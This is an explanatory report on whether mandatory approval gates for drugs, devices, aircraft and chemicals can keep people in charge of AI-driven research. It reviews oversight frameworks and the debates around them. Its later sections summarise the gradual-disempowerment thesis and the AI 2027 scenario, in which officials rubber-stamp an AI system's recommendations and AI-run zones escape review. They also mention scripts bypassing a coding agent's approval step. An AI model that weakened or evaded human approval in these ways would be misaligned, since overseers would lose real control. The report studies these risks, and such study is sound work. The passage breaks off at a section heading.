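# Whether mandatory approval gates can act as durable human oversight of AI-driven research

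## How approval works for drugs, devices, aircraft and chemicals

An approval gate is a legal rule that bars a product or activity until a public authority permits it. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and an airline may not carry passengers in a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified both the design and the individual aircraft. The FDA also runs an approval gate for medical devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs one for new industrial chemicals. The company or person legally responsible for a submission is called the applicant, or in drug law the sponsor.

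An approval gate makes an official decide, before a product reaches the public, whether the company may launch it. Under registration, inspection and liability rules, which governments also use for risky products, the company decides when to launch. A registration rule requires the company to file information, after which it may go ahead without anyone at the authority having to judge the product first. Inspectors check factories and goods, usually once production is running, and can order a stop when they find a fault. Liability applies later still, when someone who has been harmed sues and a court makes the manufacturer pay. Most regimes combine approval with some of these tools. The FDA, for instance, keeps inspecting the factories that make drugs it has approved.

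Congress built the American drug gate in two steps, each after a disaster. As the AI Now Institute recounts, a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir killed more than a hundred people before the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to apply to the FDA with proof of a drug's safety before marketing it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it, Congress also required proof that a drug works. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by finding the file incomplete before each sixty-day period ended. The 1962 amendments reversed this rule, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. In this report, the review clock is the time a law or agreement gives the authority to decide, and the default rule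 is what happens if the authority hasn't decided when that time runs out.

These approval systems developed around research done by people. In AI-driven research, AI systems generate, select or test a large share of the proposals, and can work much faster than human teams. Whether an approval gate keeps people in charge of such research depends on what the person deciding on approval can do.

### When a person at the gate really oversees

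In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of overseeing AI systems to be reducing risk, and they name four things a person needs to do it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means having an action available that really changes the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and pick the action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to settle on a course and follow it through, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A stop button with no working connection gives its user no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". A supervisor of self-driving vehicles may have a working button but lack self-control because the work is so dull that their attention drifts.

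Sterz and colleagues had in mind someone supervising a machine while it runs. Carried over to an approval gate, their conditions give a working test with four parts:

- The activity must pass the gate. Sterz and colleagues can take this for granted, since their overseer already has a system to watch. A regulator can't. Circumvention means reaching the market or the experiment without the review the law intends, by lawful or unlawful means, and where it is easy the official's powers hardly matter.
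- Someone can refuse. This is causal power, and it has to belong to an identifiable person or office.
- That person can judge. Here the other three conditions come in: the official needs the information, the time and the understanding to decide, and has to decide for the public. A backlog, meaning submissions received and not yet decided, eats into the time. Delegation, in which the applicant's staff, a third party or a software tool does part of the review, can leave the official without the understanding. Regulatory capture is the steering of an authority toward the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's, and it damages the intention.
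- The refusal holds. If the applicant can proceed anyway, or a superior or a court readily undoes the decision, the power to refuse was a pseudo-option.

Oversight is meaningful if it passes all four parts, and durable if it still passes when submissions, AI capability and outside pressure all rise. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs, so assessing any real gate will require some judgement about what is good enough.

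Later researchers mostly agree on what oversight requires. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also hold that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of control. But they measure effectiveness differently, by whether harms become rarer and less severe. This difference matters for approval gates because an official with full information, ample time and good intentions could still make a false approval, by approving a product that does not work or whose harms outweigh its benefits. The four-part test shows whether a person is really deciding, but only evidence about outcomes can show how often that person decides well.

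People who are competent and free to disagree can also have the power to refuse without the ability to judge. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties were postponed and now begin on 2 December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses.

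Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that nobody has validated the four conditions empirically. She turns them into questions about a working gate, such as whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, whether the reviewer can see the relevant evidence before deciding, and whether time pressure or a forced default determines the outcome instead. She studies software that writes code, and her own approval queue failed the audit because missing components let scripts bypass the step where they should have waited for a person. This is one engineer's case, but the method carries over well enough. One can test a gate by following something an official has refused and checking whether it stops.

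### Drugs

A medicine must pass two federal gates, one before the first human trial and one before sale. To begin the trial, the applicant files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires it to cover the trial design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and data from laboratory and animal tests or earlier human studies, so that the FDA can assess whether the drug is safe enough to try in people. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the application goes into effect after thirty days unless the agency has notified the applicant of a clinical hold, and the FDA can let the trial begin earlier. In a pilot that took applications until 30 October 2026, the FDA offered to review parts of an IND as the applicant finished them.

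A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. A companion page of FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which depend on the stage of the research. For a first-stage trial, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure for the investigators, and too little information to assess the risk. A clearly deficient design is a ground only for later trials. The head of the FDA division handling the file usually issues the order. This reverses the default, and the applicant must wait until the FDA lifts the hold, although the agency must answer within thirty days of receiving a complete response.

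FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains that the applicant must also commit to obtaining the subjects' informed consent and a review by an institutional review board, the ethics committee that examines research on people. No trial under an IND may start without that board's approval, so even when the FDA does not respond, a group of people has reviewed the plan and agreed to it.

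Trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage, typically in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials provide fuller evidence of benefit and harm from several hundred to several thousand patients. A trial meant to supply the main evidence that a drug works is called a pivotal trial and is usually in phase 3. Later trials under the same IND do not require another thirty-day wait. The applicant may begin each one after submitting the plan to the FDA and obtaining the ethics board's approval, but the FDA can impose a hold at any time.

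The second gate is the marketing application. The applicant submits full reports of its investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The U.S. Code lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse approval, and several of them concern missing evidence rather than proven danger: inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show the drug is safe, too little information to tell whether it is safe, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the label claims. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug works. The plural "investigations" has long been read as calling for two trials. The statute also lets the FDA accept a single trial together with confirmatory evidence, and in 2026 the FDA issued revised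 draft guidance to clarify when it may do so.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the agency sixty days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review. If it is, another 180 days begin, which the FDA and the applicant can extend by agreement. The review ends in an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which explains what is preventing approval. In practice the agency follows a different timetable. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of review, and in return, as FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* describes, the agency has committed to performance goals that come up for renewal every five years. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal is a decision within ten months of the end of the sixty-day filing period, or six months if the drug has priority status. If the FDA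 misses either the legal deadline or the agreed one, the drug is not automatically approved and stays off the market.

The FDA refuses applications often enough for refusal to be a real option. Its preliminary figures show that it approved 76 per cent of the priority applications filed in fiscal 2024, and 68 per cent of the standard ones, in the first round of review. Refusals are also fairly hard to overturn. An applicant can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, but under the U.S. Code the judges must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise.

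### Medical devices

Federal law sorts medical devices, from tongue depressors to artificial hearts, into three classes by risk. Unless it is exempt, a new device reaches the market by one of three routes.

Most devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the amended 1938 Act. At least ninety days before selling a device, the applicant must notify the FDA and argue that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use and either the same technology or a different technology with evidence that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The reviewer therefore compares the new device with an older one rather than deciding from scratch whether it is safe and effective. The FDA has ninety days to respond, not counting time spent waiting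 for the applicant to answer questions. If the FDA does not respond, the device is not cleared, because by law a new device belongs to the highest risk class and needs full approval until the FDA finds it equivalent to an existing device or places it in a lower class.

A device with no suitable predecessor but only low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The applicant asks the FDA to place the device in one of the two lower classes, arguing that general rules for all devices, plus special requirements for this type where needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The statute allows 120 days for a decision, but the agency's agreed goal is 150. A successful request also creates a new category, so many later products can go through the lighter 510(k) review by using the first device as their comparison.

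Premarket approval is the demanding route, used for devices in the highest-risk class, which includes many that sustain life. The applicant must supply valid scientific evidence, generally including clinical data, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA has 180 days to review the application, and again the device cannot be sold without an approval order. Trials of risky devices work much like drug trials. If an ethics board has approved the trial, the applicant may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the request unless the agency refuses.

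In the European Union, manufacturers of most devices above the lowest risk class hire a notified body to assess the device and issue the certificate, and no public agency approves it. A notified body is usually a private company that a national authority has designated.

### Aircraft

The FAA separates three things that drug law largely treats together: the design, the factory and the individual product.

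A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. The applicant, normally the company that designed the aircraft, must show by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness standards for its category. These standards are far more specific than anything in drug law. They set out, for example, the loads that a structure must bear and how an aircraft must perform after an engine fails. When a design has a novel feature that the existing standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, so some requirements are set during the approval process. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. It can let the manufacturer's staff make many of these findings on its behalf.

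A production certificate permits the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design. To get one, the manufacturer must show that its quality system is good enough to ensure that each aircraft matches that design. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and flying without one is unlawful. The owner applies for it, and the FAA issues it after finding that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in condition for safe operation. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can make test flights, whereas a drug trial can start by default after thirty days.

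No statute sets a deadline for the FAA to decide on a type certificate, but applicants face a time limit. An application for a large transport aircraft is valid for five years and most others for three, after which the applicant has to reapply or accept newer standards. The company and the FAA agree on a schedule, and if it slips, the aircraft cannot enter service until the FAA issues the certificate.

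### Chemicals

A company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the EPA's inventory must first file a premanufacture notice under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The notice describes the substance, its intended uses, the expected volume and the likely exposure of workers and the public. The largest difference from drug approval, where the company has to supply the evidence, is that the law prescribes no minimum set of tests. The company must submit any test data it has, but the EPA often has to estimate the hazard from the molecule's structure and from what it knows about similar substances.

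The EPA has ninety days to review a new chemical, which it can extend to 180 for good cause, and must then make a finding. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists five possible findings. If the agency finds that the substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead without restrictions. If it finds that it has insufficient information, that the substance may present an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment will be exposed to it in substantial quantities, it issues an order. The order can limit how the company makes and uses the chemical or, on the first two of those findings, forbid production until the company has done more testing. If the EPA finds that the substance does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it.

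If the EPA makes no finding within the ninety days, it must refund the company's fee and still make the decision, and the company must keep waiting. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, the company could start once the ninety days had passed.

The EPA has rarely used its power to refuse outright. Of the 2,267 notices it completed between June 2016 and April 2025, 777 ended in permission without restrictions and 1,001 in permission with restrictions. Companies withdrew 466, some perhaps because they expected an unfavorable decision. Only 23, about one in a hundred, ended in a ban or a bar pending more information. In March 2024 a federal appeals court struck down nine of the ten such orders that the agency had issued in that fiscal year. The low number of refusals does not prove that the gate is weak, because the EPA usually attaches conditions when it objects.

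The European Union relies mainly on registration under its REACH regulation. The company sends a file of safety data to the European Chemicals Agency and may start production three weeks later unless the agency has told it otherwise.

### When the authority says nothing

Setting the American gates side by side brings out how much turns on the default rule.

| Gate | What the authority looks for | Review clock | If the clock runs out |
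|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial (IND) | No unreasonable risk to subjects | 30 days | Trial may start, given ethics board approval |
| Drug marketing application | Safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | 60 days to accept the file, then 180; agreed goal of 10 or 6 months | No sale |
| Trial of a risky device | Risks that the expected benefits justify | 30 days | Trial may start, given ethics board approval |
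| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale | 90 days | No sale |
| De Novo request | Reasonable assurance from general or special controls | 120 days; agreed goal of 150 | No sale |
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 180 days | No sale |
| Aircraft certificates | Compliance with airworthiness standards | None fixed for the type certificate | No entry into service |
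| Premanufacture notice | Unreasonable risk not likely | 90 days, extendable to 180 | No production |

If the FDA does not respond to an application, drug and device research may begin, but products may not go on sale. A plausible reason is that a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have consented and whom doctors monitor, whereas a product on sale may reach anyone. One exception in the trial rules fits this reading. For some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, the applicant may not proceed without the FDA's written authorisation, according to the copy of the federal rules at CustomsMobile. In those cases, the FDA's silence prevents the research from starting.

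When submissions pile up at a gate where silence blocks, the queue gets longer. The delay hurts applicants and the people waiting for the product, which gives them a reason to press for a quicker or looser review. If silence permits, no submission can wait past the deadline, so reviews become less thorough instead. The FDA saw this problem long before AI. In its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency defended its procedure for clinical holds on the ground that the thirty-day rule leaves reviewers "little time to decide". Software engineers would say that such a gate fails open when officials' attention breaks down. Jarmak uses the term for a control that stops enforcing its boundary when something it depends on breaks down.

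A blocking default is not necessarily the better form of oversight, because it guarantees that nothing passes without a signature but not that the signer thought carefully about it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in every decision from an overseer, who watches a process and can step in when needed. On those definitions, the FDA official who reads an IND is an overseer, and the one who signs a marketing approval is a necessary link. A necessary link who merely rubber-stamps applications provides no meaningful oversight, and an official with a long queue and an impatient applicant will be strongly tempted to do that.

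## Three views of what approval gates can do

When AI systems multiply the proposals arriving at an approval gate, officials might keep deciding at the pace the evidence allows, or they might stay in their jobs but lose control over the decisions. The public might also conclude that the protection isn't worth the wait. Each view has serious advocates. Most of them write about AI and society in general and mention drugs, aircraft or chemicals as examples, so readers often have to work out what their arguments imply for approval gates.

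### Gates hold because proof takes time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and both from adoption, when people and organisations start using the products. Methods can improve very fast, but AI benefits or harms people only when someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, factory owners gained little from electric power because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

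They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, and they cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices as an example of regulation that keeps it slow. Applied to approval gates, their argument has three premises. A new product helps or harms the public only once people use it. The law forbids that use until the applicant has produced evidence. The evidence has to come from trials and tests in the physical world, which take time however capable the system that designed the product. So even if AI produces a hundred times as many candidate drugs, each still has to wait for a trial in people and a decision by a human official, who can refuse it.

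Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of why proof takes time is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets them drive in harder conditions, where they collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because every round puts people at risk and companies could widen the testing only gradually. Drug testing has the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt societies will let anyone scale up experiments on people quickly, and don't think societies should.

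They also have some evidence that a refusal can hold against a well-funded company. Cruise, a self-driving car firm, expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They think losing the licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They also write that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to encourage its use.

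Other examples in the essay fit the argument less well. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One flaw was that the model based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The case shows that some faults appear only in real use, but hospitals were already using the tool by then, so any review it had gone through had missed the fault. Social media fits the argument even less well. Companies competed to make their feeds depend more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because harm from a feed is much harder to trace than harm from a crash. Harm from drugs falls somewhere in between. A heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other, and it takes a controlled trial to tell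 them apart.

The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi make the case for drugs in particular in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). They argue that AI mainly helps to find a promising molecule and does little to shorten the work of showing that the molecule helps patients at a tolerable risk. Patients differ in age, genes, diet and earlier treatment, and most drugs that enter human testing fail. Anthropic has announced an AI model with tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster, but Epstein and Niazi don't expect the whole path from idea to pharmacy, which takes ten to fifteen years, to speed up that much. Once discovery is quick, testing and approval limit how soon new drugs reach patients, so the FDA's decision matters more than before, and they write that AI would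 "sharpen" the agency's role as gatekeeper.

Epstein and Niazi want the FDA to state which uncertainty each major piece of evidence is meant to resolve, and to accept any evidence that resolves it. They do not defend every existing requirement. For a biosimilar, a near copy of a complex biological medicine, laboratory comparison with the original can answer most of the question, and an extra trial of effectiveness may add little. For an Alzheimer's drug whose target has never been tested in people, a real trial is necessary. When an applicant relies on an AI model, reviewers should be able to see its training data, assumptions and ways of failing, and someone should have checked its predictions against real patients' outcomes.

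This is harder for an official than applying a fixed rule, because the official has to decide for each drug how much uncertainty remains and whether a model can settle it. The applicant will always have a reason to argue that little remains. Epstein and Niazi themselves expect companies to press for smaller or shorter trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of effectiveness.

The AI Now Institute adds that much of the evidence about drugs exists only because of the FDA's approval gate. Drug companies used to be secretive, much as AI companies are now. They invest in research and documentation because they cannot sell drugs without it. The FDA also analyses their data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers have provided a further check where the FDA's review was not rigorous enough. On this account, a weaker gate would let some bad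 drugs through, and companies would stop producing some of the knowledge that doctors and insurers use to judge the good ones.

#### Whether a gate is a brittle chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor may seem unlikely to support approval gates. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nonproliferation here means limiting who can obtain powerful AI models, for instance by licensing their release. They prefer resilience, meaning defences across society that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

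Most of their reasons do not carry over to drugs or aircraft. They argue that governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. A drug does have bottlenecks, since someone has to manufacture it, ship it and persuade doctors to prescribe it. A mistaken drug approval also lets through only one drug, which the FDA can later withdraw, whereas nobody can recall a powerful model after it leaks.

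Narayanan and Kapoor also list three features of what they call extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. Drug approval has only the first, because the applicant bears the burden for its own product and Congress passed the statute in the ordinary way.

The warning does apply to anyone who treats the gate as the main way of overseeing AI-driven research. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls applied in advance suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to know before people use it. They also expect that a person who must approve every decision an AI system makes will either start approving them without real review or lose out to a less safe competitor. An official who approves one finished product at a time is better placed, but knows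 little about the thousands of choices that led to it. Their reasoning supports using a gate as one layer of oversight alongside auditing and monitoring, but not relying on it alone to keep people in charge of the research.

#### Slow by nature and slow by law

The premise that proof takes time mixes two kinds of delay. Cells and patients take time to respond to a treatment, which no legislature can change. The legal requirement for a trial is a political choice, and Congress could relax it.

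Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, partly accept this. They describe a familiar exchange in which one person predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and another replies that clinical trials, not discovery, are the bottleneck. They think the reply is correct, but only as a "starting point" for asking whether testing could be faster, what prevents testing by computer simulation, and how governments might rethink the institutions that regulate it. They write that existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but also need serious reform. Their position is closer to saying that gates can hold if governments rebuild them in time, which is a weaker claim than that gates will hold as they are. The earlier essay had already conceded that regulators might act too late if people adopted AI very quickly in consequential work,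 though in 2025 it reported finding no example of that.

### Gates give way while the law stays the same

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. The paper does not discuss approval gates, though it says similar arguments could be made about research.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions have always depended on people to do their work. A state depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can object, delay or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it appears to, because nobody has ever seen an institution without it. In their view, as AI systems take over the work, institutions stop depending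 on people, and the explicit controls weaken as well.

An approval gate gives humans explicit control through the statute and implicit control through its staff. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the FDA needed a person to read the file. If AI systems wrote the applications, analysed the data and drafted the reviews, the statute could remain in force and an official could still sign. But the official would depend on work too fast and complex to check, and anyone who tried to check it might need more AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards could stay in place and still "struggle to exercise real control".

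Two further premises explain why nobody would stop this. The first is that, under competition, companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI, and countries that rely on people for regulation fall behind countries that automate it. The second is that companies that profit from AI spend part of the profit to influence policy, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the policy then helps them profit more. On this view, a gate keeps its legal form while the people who run it lose the time and understanding to judge, and eventually the political backing to refuse.

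Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, such as a strong state to restrain the companies, can backfire because it shifts the burden onto the institution that still works and leaves it more exposed. For a regulator, this means that the more money depends on an approval, the stronger the incentive to influence whoever grants it.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that unregulated competition erodes safety, but dispute that the erosion has to continue. In steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, companies competed by cutting corners because other people bore the consequences, and this ended once regulation made the companies bear them. An approval gate binds every applicant in a country, so a careful company has less to fear from a careless domestic competitor. The argument from competition is therefore strongest between countries and in research that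 no gate covers.

The two groups also describe the present differently. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human labour, which is subject to minimum wages, safety standards and income tax. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated, whether or not anyone uses AI in them. Both can be right, since a new drug needs approval even if the AI system that discovered it worked under few rules.

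Kulveit and colleagues propose a mechanism and support it largely by historical analogy. Their most developed analogy is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue, needs its citizens less, and tends to heed them less. This is a reasonable analogy for a government funded by taxes on AI profits, but it is little help in predicting how quickly a particular agency would decline or whether a legislature would notice and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. An approval gate is one of the few existing institutions with a legal duty to interrupt that progress, at least where it takes the form of a product, but whether it would do so under pressure is disputed.

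#### A scenario in which the gate survives and stops mattering

*AI 2027* is a narrative scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025 to make their expectations concrete. It is useful here because the FDA appears in it, though it is not evidence that the events it describes will happen.

In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI systems produce new medicines every week by 2028. The medicines still go through the FDA, which moves faster than ever before but is still "excruciatingly slow". Meanwhile the United States and China, each fearing the other's weapons, create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories. In these zones an AI system acts as central planner and the government waives red tape. A year later, early investors are so rich that governments around the world readily agree to more zones.

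In this story, the drug gate stays in place and officials keep reviewing medicines, while the activity that decides everyone's future takes place under an exemption. Elsewhere in the government, the leading AI system still needs permission for major decisions, but officials nearly always accept its recommendations. They can refuse but have no independent way to judge the recommendations.

The scenario assumes that AI becomes vastly better than people in every field, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor think is incoherent as people usually conceive it. But *AI 2027* states that its story would make sense even if the system were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, the government grants the exemption mainly because it fears a rival and wants factories quickly. That motive seems the most plausible part of the story, and a country could grant such an exemption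 with AI much weaker than the scenario supposes.

### Gates cost more than they protect

People complained that approval requirements cause deaths long before modern AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued for years that drug regulators face lopsided incentives. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and the press and Congress blame the agency. But people who die waiting for a delayed drug that would have saved them seldom know what they missed. Tabarrok calls this the invisible graveyard. Officials who hear about only one kind of mistake will be too cautious about it, and will ask for more evidence and time than the public would choose if it could see both kinds. AIDS activists in the 1980s made the deaths of waiting patients very public, but most diseases have no movement that strong behind them.

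In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. If he is right, AI would make delay more harmful, because a year of needless delay would hold back as much new medicine as ten years of delay do at the ordinary pace.

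His full argument is more careful than the headline figure. He accepts that some delay is unavoidable because cells, animals and patients respond at a fixed speed and researchers must often run experiments one after another. He thinks the bureaucracy and regulatory requirements around clinical trials add further delay that serves no purpose. But he also thinks trials are slow in large part because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, and measuring a small benefit against a real harm takes a huge study.

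Standard statistics support him on this. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect it has to detect. Trials usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With those settings, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group if the drug shifts the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation, but only about 25 if the shift is four fifths. An AI system that found drugs with four times the effect would therefore cut the number of patients required sixteenfold, with no change in the law.

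When a drug works better, the time needed to prove its benefit falls much more than the time needed to prove its safety. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, however well the drug works. A strong early effect also doesn't show what happens to patients after five years.

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months, though he thinks about two months would arguably have been right. In the United States, this first clearance was an emergency authorisation, and full approval came later. But he also writes that a delay of about a year for each drug is compatible with the transformation he predicts, provided that companies test many drugs in parallel. His forecast therefore doesn't require abolishing the gate, and he objects to the part of the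 delay that produces no knowledge.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls the machinery of policy "slow and rickety" and worries that early government action on AI is at least a year behind the technology. He suggests reforms at agencies such as the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). As that headline indicates, he also wants a stricter gate for AI models, so he is not objecting to gates in general. His company offers AI tools for designing drugs, which gives him a commercial interest in faster approval.

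Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that Amodei, in an interview, conflated a drug's chance of proving safe and effective with the speed of running its trial. That chance is now about one in ten for drugs entering trials. Most AI work in biology aims to raise it, but even a trial of an excellent drug has to find sites, enrol patients and follow them. The two are still linked, because a stronger drug needs fewer patients and a smaller trial can fill sooner. The reply's second point, which is harder to answer, is that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design good drugs. Trials therefore contribute to discovery as well as testing its results, and a reform that dispensed with them could make the next generation of AI-designed drugs worse. This is also a reason to make small early trials easier to start.

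#### The case from chemicals

The chemical industry objects to delay on commercial grounds, and its argument does not involve AI. In *The Foundation Is Set* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, complains that the EPA's reviews of new chemicals are unpredictable and mostly late. Manufacturers invest in plants long before they earn anything from them, which is hard to do without knowing when the agency will decide or on what terms. The Council cites a senator's remark that a single computer chip requires more than 500 chemistries. If so, a late decision on one substance can delay products far outside the chemical industry.

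The Council sums up its aim as "Improve, not reopen". Some of the changes it supports would only make decisions quicker and more regular. But it also welcomes a bill that would forbid the EPA to assume that companies break other federal laws, including worker-safety standards. If the law requires an employer to provide gloves and ventilation, the EPA would have to judge the chemical as though every worker had them. That may be fair to careful companies, but it changes what officials may consider as well as how long they take. Proposals to speed up a gate often contain both kinds of change, and each kind needs its own justification.

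#### When more candidates make delay more costly

A larger number of drugs does not by itself make the case for a lighter gate. Suppose that each year *n* useful products and *m* harmful ones arrive. The gate delays each useful product by *d* years, at a loss to the public of *b* for each year, and it stops a share *s* of the harmful ones, each of which would have done harm *h*. Counting only these effects, the gate is worth having if

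*s* × *m* × *h* > *n* × *b* × *d*

If AI multiplies both useful and harmful candidates by ten, both sides of the comparison grow tenfold and the result stays the same. AI could make the gate do more harm than good if useful products grew faster in number than harmful ones, if each useful product did more good, or if the extra submissions lengthened the queue and raised *d*. Amodei expects the first two changes for drugs. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what amounts to a fall in *s*, where the public would still face the delay but get less protection.

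The sum omits the evidence that AI Now values, the products that companies never attempt because approval costs too much, and any value in people deciding for themselves. The last omission matters because a gate can provide meaningful oversight and still cause more deaths than it prevents. But the harm from delay affects whether such oversight can last, because pressure for a looser review will grow as that harm increases.

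### The facts on which they part

The three positions have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Amodei accepts, with Narayanan and Kapoor, that experiments on living things set a floor under the time that proof takes. Narayanan and Kapoor share with Kulveit and colleagues the expectation that a person who has to approve every decision of an AI system will not really be deciding. Part of the remaining disagreement is about values, since people differ over how many delayed cures a prevented disaster is worth. Much of it, though, depends on questions of fact:

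- How much AI-driven research has to pass a gate at all? The argument that gates hold concerns products and human trials. If most of the consequential work ends in neither, officials could judge every application perfectly and still oversee only a small part of the research.
- How much of the wait comes from biology and engineering, how much from the applicant, and how much from the authority? If officials account for a small part, faster review would save little time, and the real dispute is over how much evidence the law should demand. A large share would favour Tabarrok and Amodei. It also matters what happened to safety when authorities did speed up.
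- What do authorities do when submissions outgrow their staff? They might hire, fall behind or look less closely. Falling behind strengthens the case against delay, and looking less closely is what Kulveit and colleagues would predict.
- Does trial evidence still separate good products from bad ones when candidates are cheap? A company that can test many candidates will sometimes get a favourable result by luck. Epstein and Niazi's position depends on trials remaining a reliable filter, and on officials being able to tell when something less than a trial will do.
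- Who makes the judgement behind the signature? Delegation could leave the official unable to disagree, even at a gate with no backlog and an excellent record.
- Do refusals stand when the applicant has money, desperate patients or national security on its side, and how easily can an applicant avoid asking? Cruise's lost licence is one case of a decision that held. The economic zones in *AI 2027* are an imagined case of governments removing the need for one, and a company might achieve the same by moving its trials to another country or describing its product as something that needs no approval.

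## How much AI-driven research has to pass a gate

The four American regimes cover products and, for drugs and devices, experiments on people. Most of the research that leads to a product needs no permission from a public authority, and AI speeds up this part most. For medicines this may not matter much, because a gate at the first human dose can still come in time. It matters more where the research itself is powerful or dangerous before any product is sold.

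### The first point at which someone must agree

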